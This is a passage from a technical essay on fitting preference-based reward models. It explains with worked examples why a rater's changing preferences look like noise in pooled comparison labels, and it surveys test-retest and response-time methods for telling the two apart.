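Suppose a rater compares three answers to the same question. A leads C by a constant 1.5 log-odds all year. B trails C by 1 for the first half of the year and leads it by 4 for the second half, so B's average lead over C is also 1.5. If the developer pools the year's comparisons of A with C and of B with C, the fitted lead for A is correctly 1.5. For B, the pooled win rate is the average of σ(−1) and σ(4), which is 0.625, so the fitted lead is only 0.51. The fit therefore places A about 1 log-odds unit above B, although the two have the same average value and the rater now prefers B to A by 2.5.

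Multiplying the rewards by 2.9 would raise B's lead to 1.5, but it would also raise A's to 4.4, and no positive multiplier can put B ahead of A.

Adding direct comparisons between A and B changes the fit again. A leads B by 2.5 in the first half of the year and trails by 2.5 in the second, so the labels split evenly and imply a margin of zero. No three scores can reproduce both that tie and the different leads A and B have over C. If the developer collects equal numbers of all three pairs, the best fit gives A a score of 1.09, B 0.82, and C zero. A now leads B by 0.28 instead of 0.99, so the size of its lead depends on which pairs the developer collected. The margin between A and C also shrinks, from 1.5 to 1.09, although the rater never changed her mind about those two.

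Drift has the same effect on feature weights in a linear reward. Suppose a rater puts a constant weight of 1 on accuracy, while her weight on length is +2 for the first half of the labels and −2 for the second, with both features varying as background and tone did above. The fitted weight on length is zero because the halves cancel. The fitted weight on accuracy is 0.62 instead of 1 because the model attributes the effect of length on her choices to noise, which shrinks the weight. She cared twice as much about length as about accuracy throughout, but the fitted reward depends only on accuracy. Multiplying the fitted weights by 1.6 restores the weight on accuracy but leaves the weight on length at zero.

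## Why the fit alone cannot tell drift from noise

A developer who finds a low fitted coefficient, or reward margins smaller than expected, would like to learn from the comparisons whether the rater was careless or changed her mind. If the labels are undated and cover a single pair of responses, no method of fitting can settle the question. The argument has three premises:

1. Without dates, the labels on a pair contain no information about the rater except the share that favour each response.
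2. Many different histories of preference produce the same share.
3. One of those histories is a preference that never changed, recorded with noise.

Without dates, a thousand labels on one pair reduce to a count of As and a count of Bs. The histories below all give A a win rate of 0.73, so they all produce the same fitted margin of 0.99.

| What happened | Chance that two labels from the same day agree |
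|---|---|
| The rater preferred A by 2 for 80% of the labels, then B by 2 | 79% |
| She preferred A by 2 throughout but recorded a random 20% of her labels the wrong way round | 60% |
| She preferred A by 0.99 throughout | 60% |
| She always picked A for 73% of the labels, then always picked B | 100% |
| She had no preference for 54% of the labels, then always picked A | 73% |

The histories differ in the second column, but calculating it requires knowing which labels came from the same day.

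The first two rows match exactly. After the reversal, the rater picks A with probability σ(−2), which equals 1 − σ(2). That is also the chance of finding an A on a label that a steady rater with a gap of +2 has recorded the wrong way round. (This assumes that each label has an independent 20% chance of coming from after the reversal. If the developer fixes the numbers at 800 and 200, the count of As varies somewhat less from one data set to the next, but the developer has only one data set.)

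The match can extend to any number of responses. Suppose the rater's scores all change sign for the last fifth of the labels, so that every preference she had reverses. For a pair with an original gap of Δ, the pooled win rate is

0.8σ(Δ) + 0.2σ(−Δ) = 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ)

A rater who reverses all her preferences for a fifth of her labels has the same win rate on every pair as a steady rater who records a random fifth of her labels backwards, so even unlimited undated labels would not distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives a win rate of 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). A rater who reversed all her preferences for 5% of the labels would have the same win rate, so a model with this assumption would fit her reversal perfectly.

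### What connected pairs add

Most changes of mind are partial. The rater who turned against long answers presumably still wanted accurate ones. When a change is partial, comparing a set of responses with one another can reveal more than separate win rates.

If the scores are fixed and the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats C equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how restrictive this is. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n responses could each have any win rate, but the model has only n − 1 free scores. Three responses give three win rates and two scores, which leaves one independent check on the model, while ten responses give 45 win rates and nine scores, which leaves 36.

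Pooled labels generally fail these checks, because an average of several Bradley-Terry models is not usually a Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example with three answers, the rater's view of B changed halfway through the year while A's lead over C stayed at 1.5. In the pooled labels, A ties with B, so B should also lead C by 1.5, but it leads by 0.51.

Drift can even produce a cycle in the pooled labels. Suppose a rater who never makes mistakes ranks three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, each for a third of the labels. In the pooled labels, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Fang and colleagues compare such cycles to rock-paper-scissors and note that no set of scores can reproduce them. By symmetry, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would for a rater with β = 0.

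A poor fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that the rater's preferences drifted. Suppose a steady rater prefers A to B and B to C, each by 2 in log-odds, but records a random fifth of her labels the wrong way round. The log-odds in her recorded labels are 0.99 for each pair, so under the model A should lead C by 1.97, but it leads by only 1.32. This mismatch rules out a steady rater who follows the model exactly, but not one who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

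Statisticians can also test a weaker property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C should be at least the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues explain that this holds for every model in which the win rate depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it. The formula 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ) is one such model, so a complete reversal passes the test. The three-answer example fails it. B ties with A, and A beats C 82% of the time, so B should beat C at least 82% of the time, but B's win rate is only 63%. A steady rater who records a random fifth of her labels the wrong way round would pass, so the failure rules her out. But a group of people who disagreed with one another could produce the same win rates. Fang and colleagues also mention a recent model that estimates the curve linking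 gaps to win rates from the data, instead of assuming a logistic curve. Such a model could fit a complete reversal with a curve that runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the fit would not reveal the reversal.

### How many comparisons the misfit needs

With n labels on a pair whose win rate is p, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). The combined standard error for the three pairs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy 2.8 times the combined standard error. In the three-answer example the discrepancy is 0.99, so the developer needs about 120 labels on each pair to have that chance of detecting it.

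That rater's preferences were strong, however, with gaps of up to 4. If every gap were half as large, the test would need about 2,100 labels on each pair, and if every gap were a quarter as large, about 83,000. The number rises so steeply because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, and averaging points on a straight line leaves no trace. When the gaps are very small, halving them again multiplies the number of labels needed by about 64.

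The misfit is also hard to see in the training loss. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that fitting a reward model amounts to minimising the average KL divergence between the rater's win rates and the model's. They prove that if a single annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the fit recovers her underlying preferences. The divergence can then reach zero. In a simulation with 32,768 pairs, a small neural network recovered a preference distribution with two peaks.

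For the three-answer rater, the divergence can't reach zero, but its minimum is small. The best fit has a loss of 0.90 bits per label. Giving each pair its own win rate would lower the loss by 0.016 bits, and also using the date would lower it by a further 0.36 bits, more than twenty times as much.

These calculations assume that the developer has many labels on each of three connected pairs. If every prompt has only two responses, the pairs cannot form a triangle and are connected only through the reward model, which scores all responses with one function of the prompt and the response. A neural network flexible enough to treat each prompt differently could fit the pooled win rates exactly.

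### Recovering the separate preferences

A mixture is a weighted average of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. If a developer could work out the two sets of scores from the pooled win rates, they would recover the spring and autumn preferences without needing any dates.

This is possible in principle for two sets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise win rates almost always determine both sets of scores and their shares, provided there are at least five responses and the developer knows every pair's win rate. With n responses, two sets of scores and one share make 2n − 1 unknowns. Four responses are too few because they give seven unknowns but only six win rates, while five give nine unknowns and ten win rates.

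Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues also rewrite the win rates as a system of polynomial equations. They use algebra software to confirm that the system has exactly two solutions for one numerical example. These are the same mixture with the two sets of scores swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends the result to all other values, apart from exceptions that together have zero volume. The proof extends to more responses by adding them one at a time.

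A complete reversal of rater preferences exactly halfway through the labels is one of the exceptions. Each pair's win rate is then the average of σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), which is one half, so every pair ties, whatever the original scores were.

The result also assumes exact win rates, which only unlimited data could provide. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a practical number of samples would be enough. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) gives sample sizes for a related problem in which people also choose from larger sets. If the two sets of scores have equal shares and people choose from pairs and triples, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. For unequal shares, the paper's algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with n³/ε² and choices from sets whose size grows with n. Neither sample size applies to labels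 on pairs alone.

Gradual drift is harder, because each date may have its own scores. With H sets of scores for n responses, there are Hn − 1 unknowns, so n must be at least 2H + 1 for there to be as many win rates as unknowns. A rater whose preferences changed every month for a year would have to compare every pair among at least 25 responses. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing for more than two sets of scores.

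Even a perfect solution would not identify the cause. It would give two sets of scores and a share for each, say 80% and 20%, but would not show whether the 20% came from a period of time, a minority of the raters or scattered unusual moods. If the second set were the first with every sign reversed, it could equally reflect a steady rater's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier methods relied on groups of comparisons known to come from the same set of scores. A record of which labels came from the same session would supply such groups, and dated fits use that record directly.

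### Other causes of a low coefficient

Disagreement between raters affects the pooled labels in the same way as drift. If 80% of raters prefer A by 2 and the rest prefer B by 2, A's win rate is again 0.73, but recording who gave each label would reveal the split.

Raters often have good reasons to disagree. *Diverging Preferences* divides the sources of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Only the last corresponds to rater noise. In the paper's experiments, standard reward models, including the Bradley-Terry model, could not distinguish a unanimous choice from a majority choice.

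Those models also tended to favour one response heavily when annotators disagreed. Pooling should instead produce a small margin when the vote is split. The models may have behaved differently because their training data didn't record the split. If a developer keeps only the majority choice from five votes, for instance, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote get the same label. A large margin is therefore not proof that the raters agreed, and careful raters can still produce a small one.

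Comparisons may also become harder as the model improves. Suppose a developer collects comparisons in batches, each from a newer version of the model. Early pairs often contain one good answer and one poor one, with a typical reward gap of 2, while later pairs contain two good answers with a typical gap of 0.5. A rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time at first and 62% later, even though her preferences and her care haven't changed.

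Whether the fitted β falls in this case depends on the reward model. If the model scores the later answers correctly, it predicts the 62% and β stays at 1. If it misses the improvement in the weaker answers and still scores the two answers in each pair 2 apart, the β fitted to the later batch drops to 0.25. Unlike a drifting rater, this rater would judge the early pairs the same way again.

### Missing features and situational confidence

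The reward model may also lack a feature that matters to the person. Bobu and colleagues built a method for detecting this, using the robot arm that carries cups to a table. They call β the robot's "situational confidence" and read a low value as a sign that none of the robot's available objectives explains what the person did.

The robot considers 19 combinations of weights on its three features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. It updates its belief in each pairing of weights and β according to how probable that pairing makes the person's demonstration, compared with 1,500 alternative movements. If the demonstration scores poorly under every set of weights, a high β makes it extremely improbable, so the belief shifts to low values of β. At those values, all the weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so the robot's belief about the objective barely changes. Bobu and colleagues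 suggest that the robot could then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

In the three cup-moving demonstrations described earlier, noise from a real person lowered β somewhat, while the missing feature, distance from the person's body, lowered it to the bottom of its range.

That difference was less reliable when Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people for demonstrations. The goal was to keep the cup away from a laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high values of β. When the robot combined all 12, it found the right weights, but β peaked at about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration, because two people had passed too close to the laptop.

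A missing feature also didn't always lower β. In one task, people again had to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their movements happened to stay clear of the laptop too, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A reward model could make the same mistake with drift. If a rater starts to prefer short answers, and the short answers in later batches also happen to be more accurate, the model can fit her new choices well as a preference for accuracy.

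The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight to the table and then slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural. The robot treated their demonstrations as noisy even though its features covered what they wanted. Combining all 12 gave the right weights and a reasonably high β.

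Bobu and colleagues also tested a version for people who push the arm while it moves. It estimates β from how efficient the push was. If a much gentler push would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else. In a study with 12 participants, when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, estimating β brought it significantly closer to the intended movement than using a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). Estimating β therefore helped limit what the robot learned from inputs its features couldn't explain.

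A poor fit doesn't reveal its cause. Bobu and colleagues say perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot without the right objective may still explain a person's input fairly well and treat the difference as slight noise. The risk grows with the range of objectives the robot can represent, because one is then more likely to fit by accident. They expect that only more data, and more varied data, can expose the error. Chatbot reward models are neural networks, which can represent far more objectives than the robot's three weights can, so the warning applies more strongly to them.

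The method also cannot tell whether the robot's set of objectives or the Boltzmann model of human choice is wrong. Bobu and colleagues leave the case of people who change their minds over time to future work. Such a change would also lower β, and β alone would not show whether the cause was a change of mind, a missing feature, or an unsteady hand.

### Scale and taste in choice modelling

The difficulty that Hess and Train described in surveys of consumer choice is part of a longer argument among economists. Economists use "scale" for differences in how strongly people respond to all the listed factors, and "taste" for differences in the relative weights people give those factors. Scale corresponds to β and taste to the reward.

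Fiebig and colleagues published the generalised multinomial logit model in 2010 to account for differences between people in both scale and weights. Hess and Rose replied in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* (2012) that attempts to separate the two are misguided. They accepted that people differ in scale, but disputed that the models could isolate the difference. Hess and Train later showed that the older mixed logit model, which lets weights vary between people and allows any correlation among them, already covers differences in scale. The generalised model is a restricted form of mixed logit and, as researchers typically use it, allows for differences in scale but not for other sources of correlation. One model can therefore fit better than another because of the distribution of weights it assumes, so a better fit alone does not measure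 how consistent people are.

*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with travellers choosing between routes that differ in cost, travel time and number of changes. Suppose a richer traveller will pay twice as much as an average one to save an hour. In one model, she cares half as much about cost, while in another she cares as much about cost as anyone but twice as much about time and changes.

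Both models imply the same willingness to pay, because the second doubles every weight in the first. If random error has the same variance for everyone, the second traveller's choices follow the listed factors more closely, and enough data will distinguish the models. Hess points out in a footnote that the models cannot be distinguished if the variance may change with income.

The economists usually know which choices came from the same person, and they still face this difficulty. Dating a drifting rater's labels would help in the same way and have the same limit. Suppose that in spring she prefers A to B by 2 and B to C by 1, and in autumn by 1 and 0.5. Dated labels would show that both margins had halved, but not whether she cared less about the differences or judged them less carefully. If the autumn margins were −1 and 0.5 instead, no change in her consistency could explain why her preference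 between A and B had reversed.

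## Tests that separate drift from noise, and what they have found

Asking a rater the same question twice gives a developer information that a fit to single answers can't provide. The rater in the earlier example preferred the long answer by a margin of 2 for the first 80% of her labels and the short one by the same margin afterwards. She follows her current preference 88% of the time, so two of her answers from the same period agree 79% of the time. An answer from before the reversal agrees with one from after it only if exactly one of them goes against her preference at the time, which happens 21% of the time. A steady rater with a margin of 0.99 has the same pooled win rate but agrees with herself 60% of the time, however far apart the two answers are.

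### Repeating a question after short and long intervals

Suppose the rater picks A with probability p₁ on one date and p₂ on another. If she judges afresh each time, then

average agreement within dates − agreement across dates = (p₁ − p₂)²

For the reversal, agreement drops by (0.88 − 0.12)² = 0.58, from 79% within dates to 21% across them, and about ten repeats at each interval would reveal it. Smaller changes are much harder to detect because the drop in agreement is the square of the change in her probability of choosing the long answer. If her preference for that answer had only weakened, from a gap of 2 to a gap of 1, her agreement would fall from 70% within dates to 68% across them. A developer would need about 6,700 repeats at each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

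Agreement across dates also falls when a rater becomes less careful. If the rater still preferred the long answer but inattention reduced her effective gap from 2 to 0.5, the formula would give a difference of 7 percentage points even though her preference had not changed. The developer can catch this by measuring short-interval agreement separately on each date. The inattentive rater's rate falls from 79% to 53%, while the rate of the rater who reversed her preference stays at 79%.

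It is hard to separate drift from noise when a survey repeats its questions at only one interval. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked people in central Germany about the effects of wind farms on the landscape, then put the same five questions to them eleven months later. Each question had three options, and 59% of the choices were the same both times. The changed answers may not be drift, because error alone can produce a figure that low. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents answered one three-option question twice in a single survey, and only 57.9% of their choices matched. The people and the questions were different, so the Kenyan figure doesn't show how often the Germans would have contradicted themselves on the same day.

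*Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* compares scores on immediate repetition and after a month. Participants took tests of how they trade smaller, earlier rewards against larger, later ones, in three rounds over two sessions. Scores changed little at either interval. One family of tests was more reliable than the others on immediate repetition, and the researchers suspect that its answers were easier to remember and reuse.

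Researchers can measure noise alone by choosing a subject on which people rarely change their minds. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* uses life values, which typically shift over years, and repeats the questions within minutes, so reversals are almost certainly errors. Its finding also matters for labelling projects. If the error rate depends on the question format, a developer who changes the format halfway through a project will change β even if no rater's preferences change.

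### True preferences and errors

Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model turns the repeated question into an estimate. It uses Birnbaum and Wan's design, with each question asked twice per session and the true preference assumed fixed within a session. Let t be the share of sessions in which the rater truly prefers A, and e the chance that any one answer departs from her true preference. The two answers in a session are then

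- both A with probability t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e²
- both B with probability te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)²
- A then B with probability e(1 − e), and B then A with the same probability.

The share of sessions with mixed answers determines e. The share with two As minus the share with two Bs equals (2t − 1)(1 − 2e), which gives t. The rater in the running example gives mixed answers in 21% of sessions, so e is 0.12. She gives two As in 62% of sessions and two Bs in 17%, so t is 0.8. The steady rater with the same pooled win rate gives mixed answers in 40% of sessions, and the same equations give t = 1 and e = 0.27. The estimate requires a record of which labels came from the same session, but not their dates.

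It also does not account for the order of sessions. A rater who preferred B in a fifth of her sessions, scattered throughout, would give the same result as one who changed her mind for good. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan extend the model with a Markov process, in which the chance of each true preference in the next session depends on the true preference in the current session.

Memory is a more serious problem. Suppose the steady rater remembers and repeats her first answer 47% of the time, and otherwise judges again from scratch.

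| Rater | Both A | Both B | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversed after 80% of sessions | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| Steady, margin 0.99 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| Steady, margin 0.99, repeats a remembered answer 47% of the time | 62% | 17% | 21% |

The first and last rows are identical, so a developer using the model would infer a reversal that never happened. A developer can tell the two raters apart by using longer intervals. Once the steady rater has forgotten her answers, she agrees with herself 60% of the time, however far apart the sessions are. The other rater still agrees with herself 79% of the time a week later, provided the reversal doesn't fall in that week. To rule out memory, a developer therefore needs at least two intervals, each too long for the rater to remember her answers.

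The model also fails if a preference changes during the session, but the data can show this. If the preference is stable, choosing A and then B should be as common as choosing B and then A, whereas a rater moving towards B would choose A and then B more often. The Kenyan survey allows a rough version of this check. The share of respondents who chose neither option rose from 3.9% to 7.9% on the repeat, but the overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly (p = 0.415).

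Finally, the model is little help with close calls. As e approaches one half, two As and two Bs become equally common whatever the value of t. If a rater is nearly indifferent between A and B, and leans slightly one way in spring and the other way in autumn, their labels contain almost no evidence of the change.

### Fitting each period separately

If nobody repeated any questions, the developer can still compare the rewards that fit different periods. The marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out the usual procedure in 1993. The analyst first fits a separate set of weights to each period and adds up the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each fit makes the observed choices. The analyst then fits one set of weights to both periods, letting only β differ between them. If the true weights are proportional, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared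 distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of weights. If the drop is larger than chance allows, a change in consistency alone can't explain the difference between the periods.

For the rater with three answers, A led C by 1.5 all year, while B trailed C by 1 in the first half and led it by 4 in the second. Suppose the developer has 100 comparisons of A with C and 100 of B with C from each half. The best fit that lets only β change sets β to zero in the first half, which means the rater was choosing at random for six months. The test statistic is about 66. If only β had changed, it would exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty, so the developer would confidently reject that explanation.

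Liebe and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their German data and found that the weights differed even after allowing for a change in scale. This is better evidence of changed preferences than the 59% figure, because the weights would have stayed proportional if respondents had only become more or less careful. The result is for the respondents as a group and does not show how many of them changed.

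A test of equal weights that does not allow for differences in scale is harder to interpret. *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* followed 154 older people in Flanders through five waves of the same survey and compared the weights from every pair of waves. Six of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. Three of the four significant differences were between the first wave and the second, third and fourth. Yet the first wave did not differ significantly from the fifth, where steady drift would have produced the largest difference. A similar pattern might appear if respondents were still learning the task in the first wave, or if they made more errors then, since the test would also detect a change in scale.

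*Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* interpreted the scale factor by itself. African-American and white patients chose between treatments twice, three months apart. The fitted scale factor fell from 2.5 to 0.3 for the African-American patients and rose from 0.4 to 2.5 for the white patients. The researchers suggest, with a caveat about statistical significance, that experience of treatment may have made the choices clearer for the white patients and harder for the African-American patients. But the patients' fitted preferences had also changed a good deal. Agreement between the two dates was 0.28 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the preferences changed, the scale factors from the two dates don't measure the same thing, and the drop to 0.3 could come from preferences that had diverged rather than from patients who had become less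 sure.

Small samples cause the reverse error, in which noise looks like drift. Weights fitted to a short session are imprecise, so two estimates of the same preference will differ. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* measures this effect using models fitted to people's behaviour in two sessions of reward tasks. When the researchers fitted each session separately, the average test–retest reliability was 0.43. When they fitted both sessions jointly and estimated the correlation within the model, it rose to 0.64. The likelihood test allows for this imprecision, but comparing two reward models by eye does not.

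### Response times

Psychologists often describe a choice as a process in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. They call this the drift-diffusion model, although its "drift" is the average rate at which evidence builds up and has nothing to do with preferences changing over the months. In the simplest version, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula, and the average decision time, as a fraction of the time taken over a toss-up, is

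tanh(Δ/2) / (Δ/2)

where Δ is the log-odds of the choice. Strong preferences produce fast decisions. A careful rater with log-odds of 6, whose preference reverses after 80% of her labels, decides in 33% of the toss-up time on both sides of the reversal. A steady rater with the same pooled win rate has log-odds of 1.38 and takes 87%. Contradictory answers that both came quickly therefore suggest a change of mind, and slow ones suggest a close call. For the noisier rater in the running example the difference is smaller, 76% against 93%, and could easily be lost in everything else that affects how long a person takes.

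Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that individual speed and task complexity distort the link between response time and strength of preference. Their method therefore ranks response times only within similar groups of comparisons, such as those from one annotator or one session. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry fit using 61–83% of the data. Ranking within sessions would also suit a search for drift, since a rater who speeds up with practice would not appear to have stronger preferences about everything. If a pair was among her quickest decisions in both spring and autumn, but she chose a different winner, her preference probably changed.

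*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* claims that a model can't adapt correctly to a new person from binary labels alone, even with unlimited data, and that adding response times solves this. The proof concerns a simple transformer that summarises the person's labels and decodes the summary with one fixed linear map, so it doesn't show that the labels lack the information. Under the paper's own assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression on enough labels from one person would recover her preference weights. Response times help more when those weights change partway through labelling, which the proof doesn't cover.

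Data from real people suggest that inconsistent answers come mostly from close calls. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people answered at least 300 questions each. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On three easy pairs, people chose the same patient more than 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, they made their usual choice 86–88% of the time. Their unusual choices took longer on average, at 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one hard pair, and 1.4 and 3.3 seconds longer for the other two.

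If people had switched cleanly from one firm preference to another, their minority answers should have been about as fast as the rest, but they were slower. People were also less stable on a pair when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally (the rank correlation was 0.54 on the hard pairs). Haste doesn't explain the reversals, because excluding the fastest answers left stability almost unchanged. But people who were in the middle of reconsidering their views would also have answered more slowly.

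### Kidney allocation over several sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable with 60 answers per model, so the researchers simulated people who applied a fixed rule perfectly and repeated the procedure on them. Models of the same simulated person agreed on 88–89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided. This evidence is weak because the simulated people never made mistakes, and models of a real person who kept the same rule but sometimes erred would also agree less often. The simulation should include a realistic error rate.

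Keswani and colleagues ran a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. A session took about 22 minutes, and the next followed about 45 hours later.

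People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most stable where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. These percentages are hard to compare with the agreement rates above because stability here means the share of a person's answers that match their more common choice. That share can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin would score about 66% on average over six presentations and 62% over ten. The score doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A participant who chose patient A in four sessions and patient B in the fifth would score 80%, the same as one who chose B in a random fifth of their answers.

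The experiment could have separated these cases. In it, 404 people each answered six repeated comparisons per session over three to five sessions. That produced nearly 10,000 pairs of answers from the same session, before outlying response times were removed, and many more from different days. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports agreement within sessions separately from agreement across days, so the 6–20% could be all noise.

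The better evidence of drift comes from the models fitted to each session. Keswani and colleagues had each pair of a person's session models predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured their agreement beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12 (p < 0.001). (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the coefficient and the stated conclusion both show a decline.) Most comparisons were new in each session, so memory can't account for the trend. The effect is small, with the interval explaining between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement. It also may not reflect steady drift, because the longest intervals all involve an early session, when participants were still getting used to the task.

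Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and of their session models. The two measures were closely related (a rank correlation of 0.65), so most people fell into the first or last group. The final column shows how evenly people spread their weight over the eight facts.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Spread of weight over the facts |
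|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Narrow at the start, and narrower with each session |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Wider at the start, then narrowing |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Wide throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Widest throughout |

In the last group, the weights given to individual facts moved a great deal, and Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. Much of that correlation is built into the measure, which adds up the squared changes in the weights from one session to the next. The total can only rise over time, even if the changes are only sampling error in models fitted to 60 answers. People who answer more erratically will also have less precise weights and so larger apparent shifts. The group could therefore contain people whose views kept changing, people who were merely noisy, or both.

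Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural Bradley-Terry model for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate for the group unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for the group stable on both, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. GPT-2, trained on everyone's pooled answers, did worse than the personal models for every group, and its error rates for the most and least stable people differed by only 5 points.

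Noise alone can produce high error, but error that grows with time since training is better evidence of drift, because a steady rater's mistakes are as hard to predict the next day as the next week. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a single session and tracked its errors over the later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases and narrowly missed significance in the other (p = 0.06). The rise was modest. If the regression in the appendix uses the natural logarithm, a model trained on the first session got about 27% of this group's choices wrong after ten further questions and about 31% after 240, compared with about 15% and 17% for the most stable group. The rise could come from preferences that moved away from the first session, or from participants who answered more randomly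 as the study went on. The unreported within-session rates would also help distinguish these explanations, since growing randomness would lower them session by session.

Participants who came to base their choices on fewer facts may have been tired or may have reached a settled view. They would contradict themselves less often in either case, so a drop in contradictions would not show which was true. The sessions lasted 22 minutes and were two days apart, which should be enough time to recover from ordinary tiredness, though not necessarily from boredom. Those who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, and the two groups with stable answers claimed to use more facts than their choices reflected. They may have cut corners, but they could equally have described their own reasoning badly. The participants' rankings of the facts and written accounts showed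 no significant difference between groups.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants who used many facts throughout either had not yet formed their preferences, in which case a developer should keep asking, or preferred to weigh each case separately. They conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a preference changed, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

### Returning to chatbot answers

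Kidney choices differ from the judgements used to train chatbots, and eight days is short compared with the length of a labelling project. Evidence on chatbot answers covers even shorter intervals. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came after three days. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. When an email later arrived on a similar topic, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

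Over two weeks, 71 conversations received both ratings. Trust changed in 40 of them and fell in 32 of those 40 (p = 0.045). Relevance changed in 54, also mostly downwards, but that difference was not statistically significant. Random error around a fixed opinion would usually raise ratings about as often as it lowered them, so the lopsided result for trust suggests a real change. But the scale had only five points, and if people began by rating most answers near the top, error could only move those ratings down.

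Interviews with the participants revealed reasons that their choices didn't show. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues by email, until a colleague told her that the policy had been repealed. She then lowered her rating. If the extension had asked her again a minute after the first rating, she would presumably have given the same answer, so the repeat-interval test would count her as having drifted. But she wanted an accurate answer on both dates, and had learned in between that she hadn't received one. For a reward model, her second rating is the better label for that answer, even for the day she gave the first.

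## What a flattened reward does under a KL penalty

A developer who runs none of these tests will train the language model on the pooled reward. In the running example, where the rater's preference reverses after 80% of her labels, that reward puts the long answer ahead by 0.99 instead of the original 2. How far training moves the model depends on the KL coefficient λ.

### The trained model in closed form

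If training finds the model with the highest possible value of average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, that model gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)Z/π_ref(y)). Substituting this into the objective for any other model π leaves

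λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

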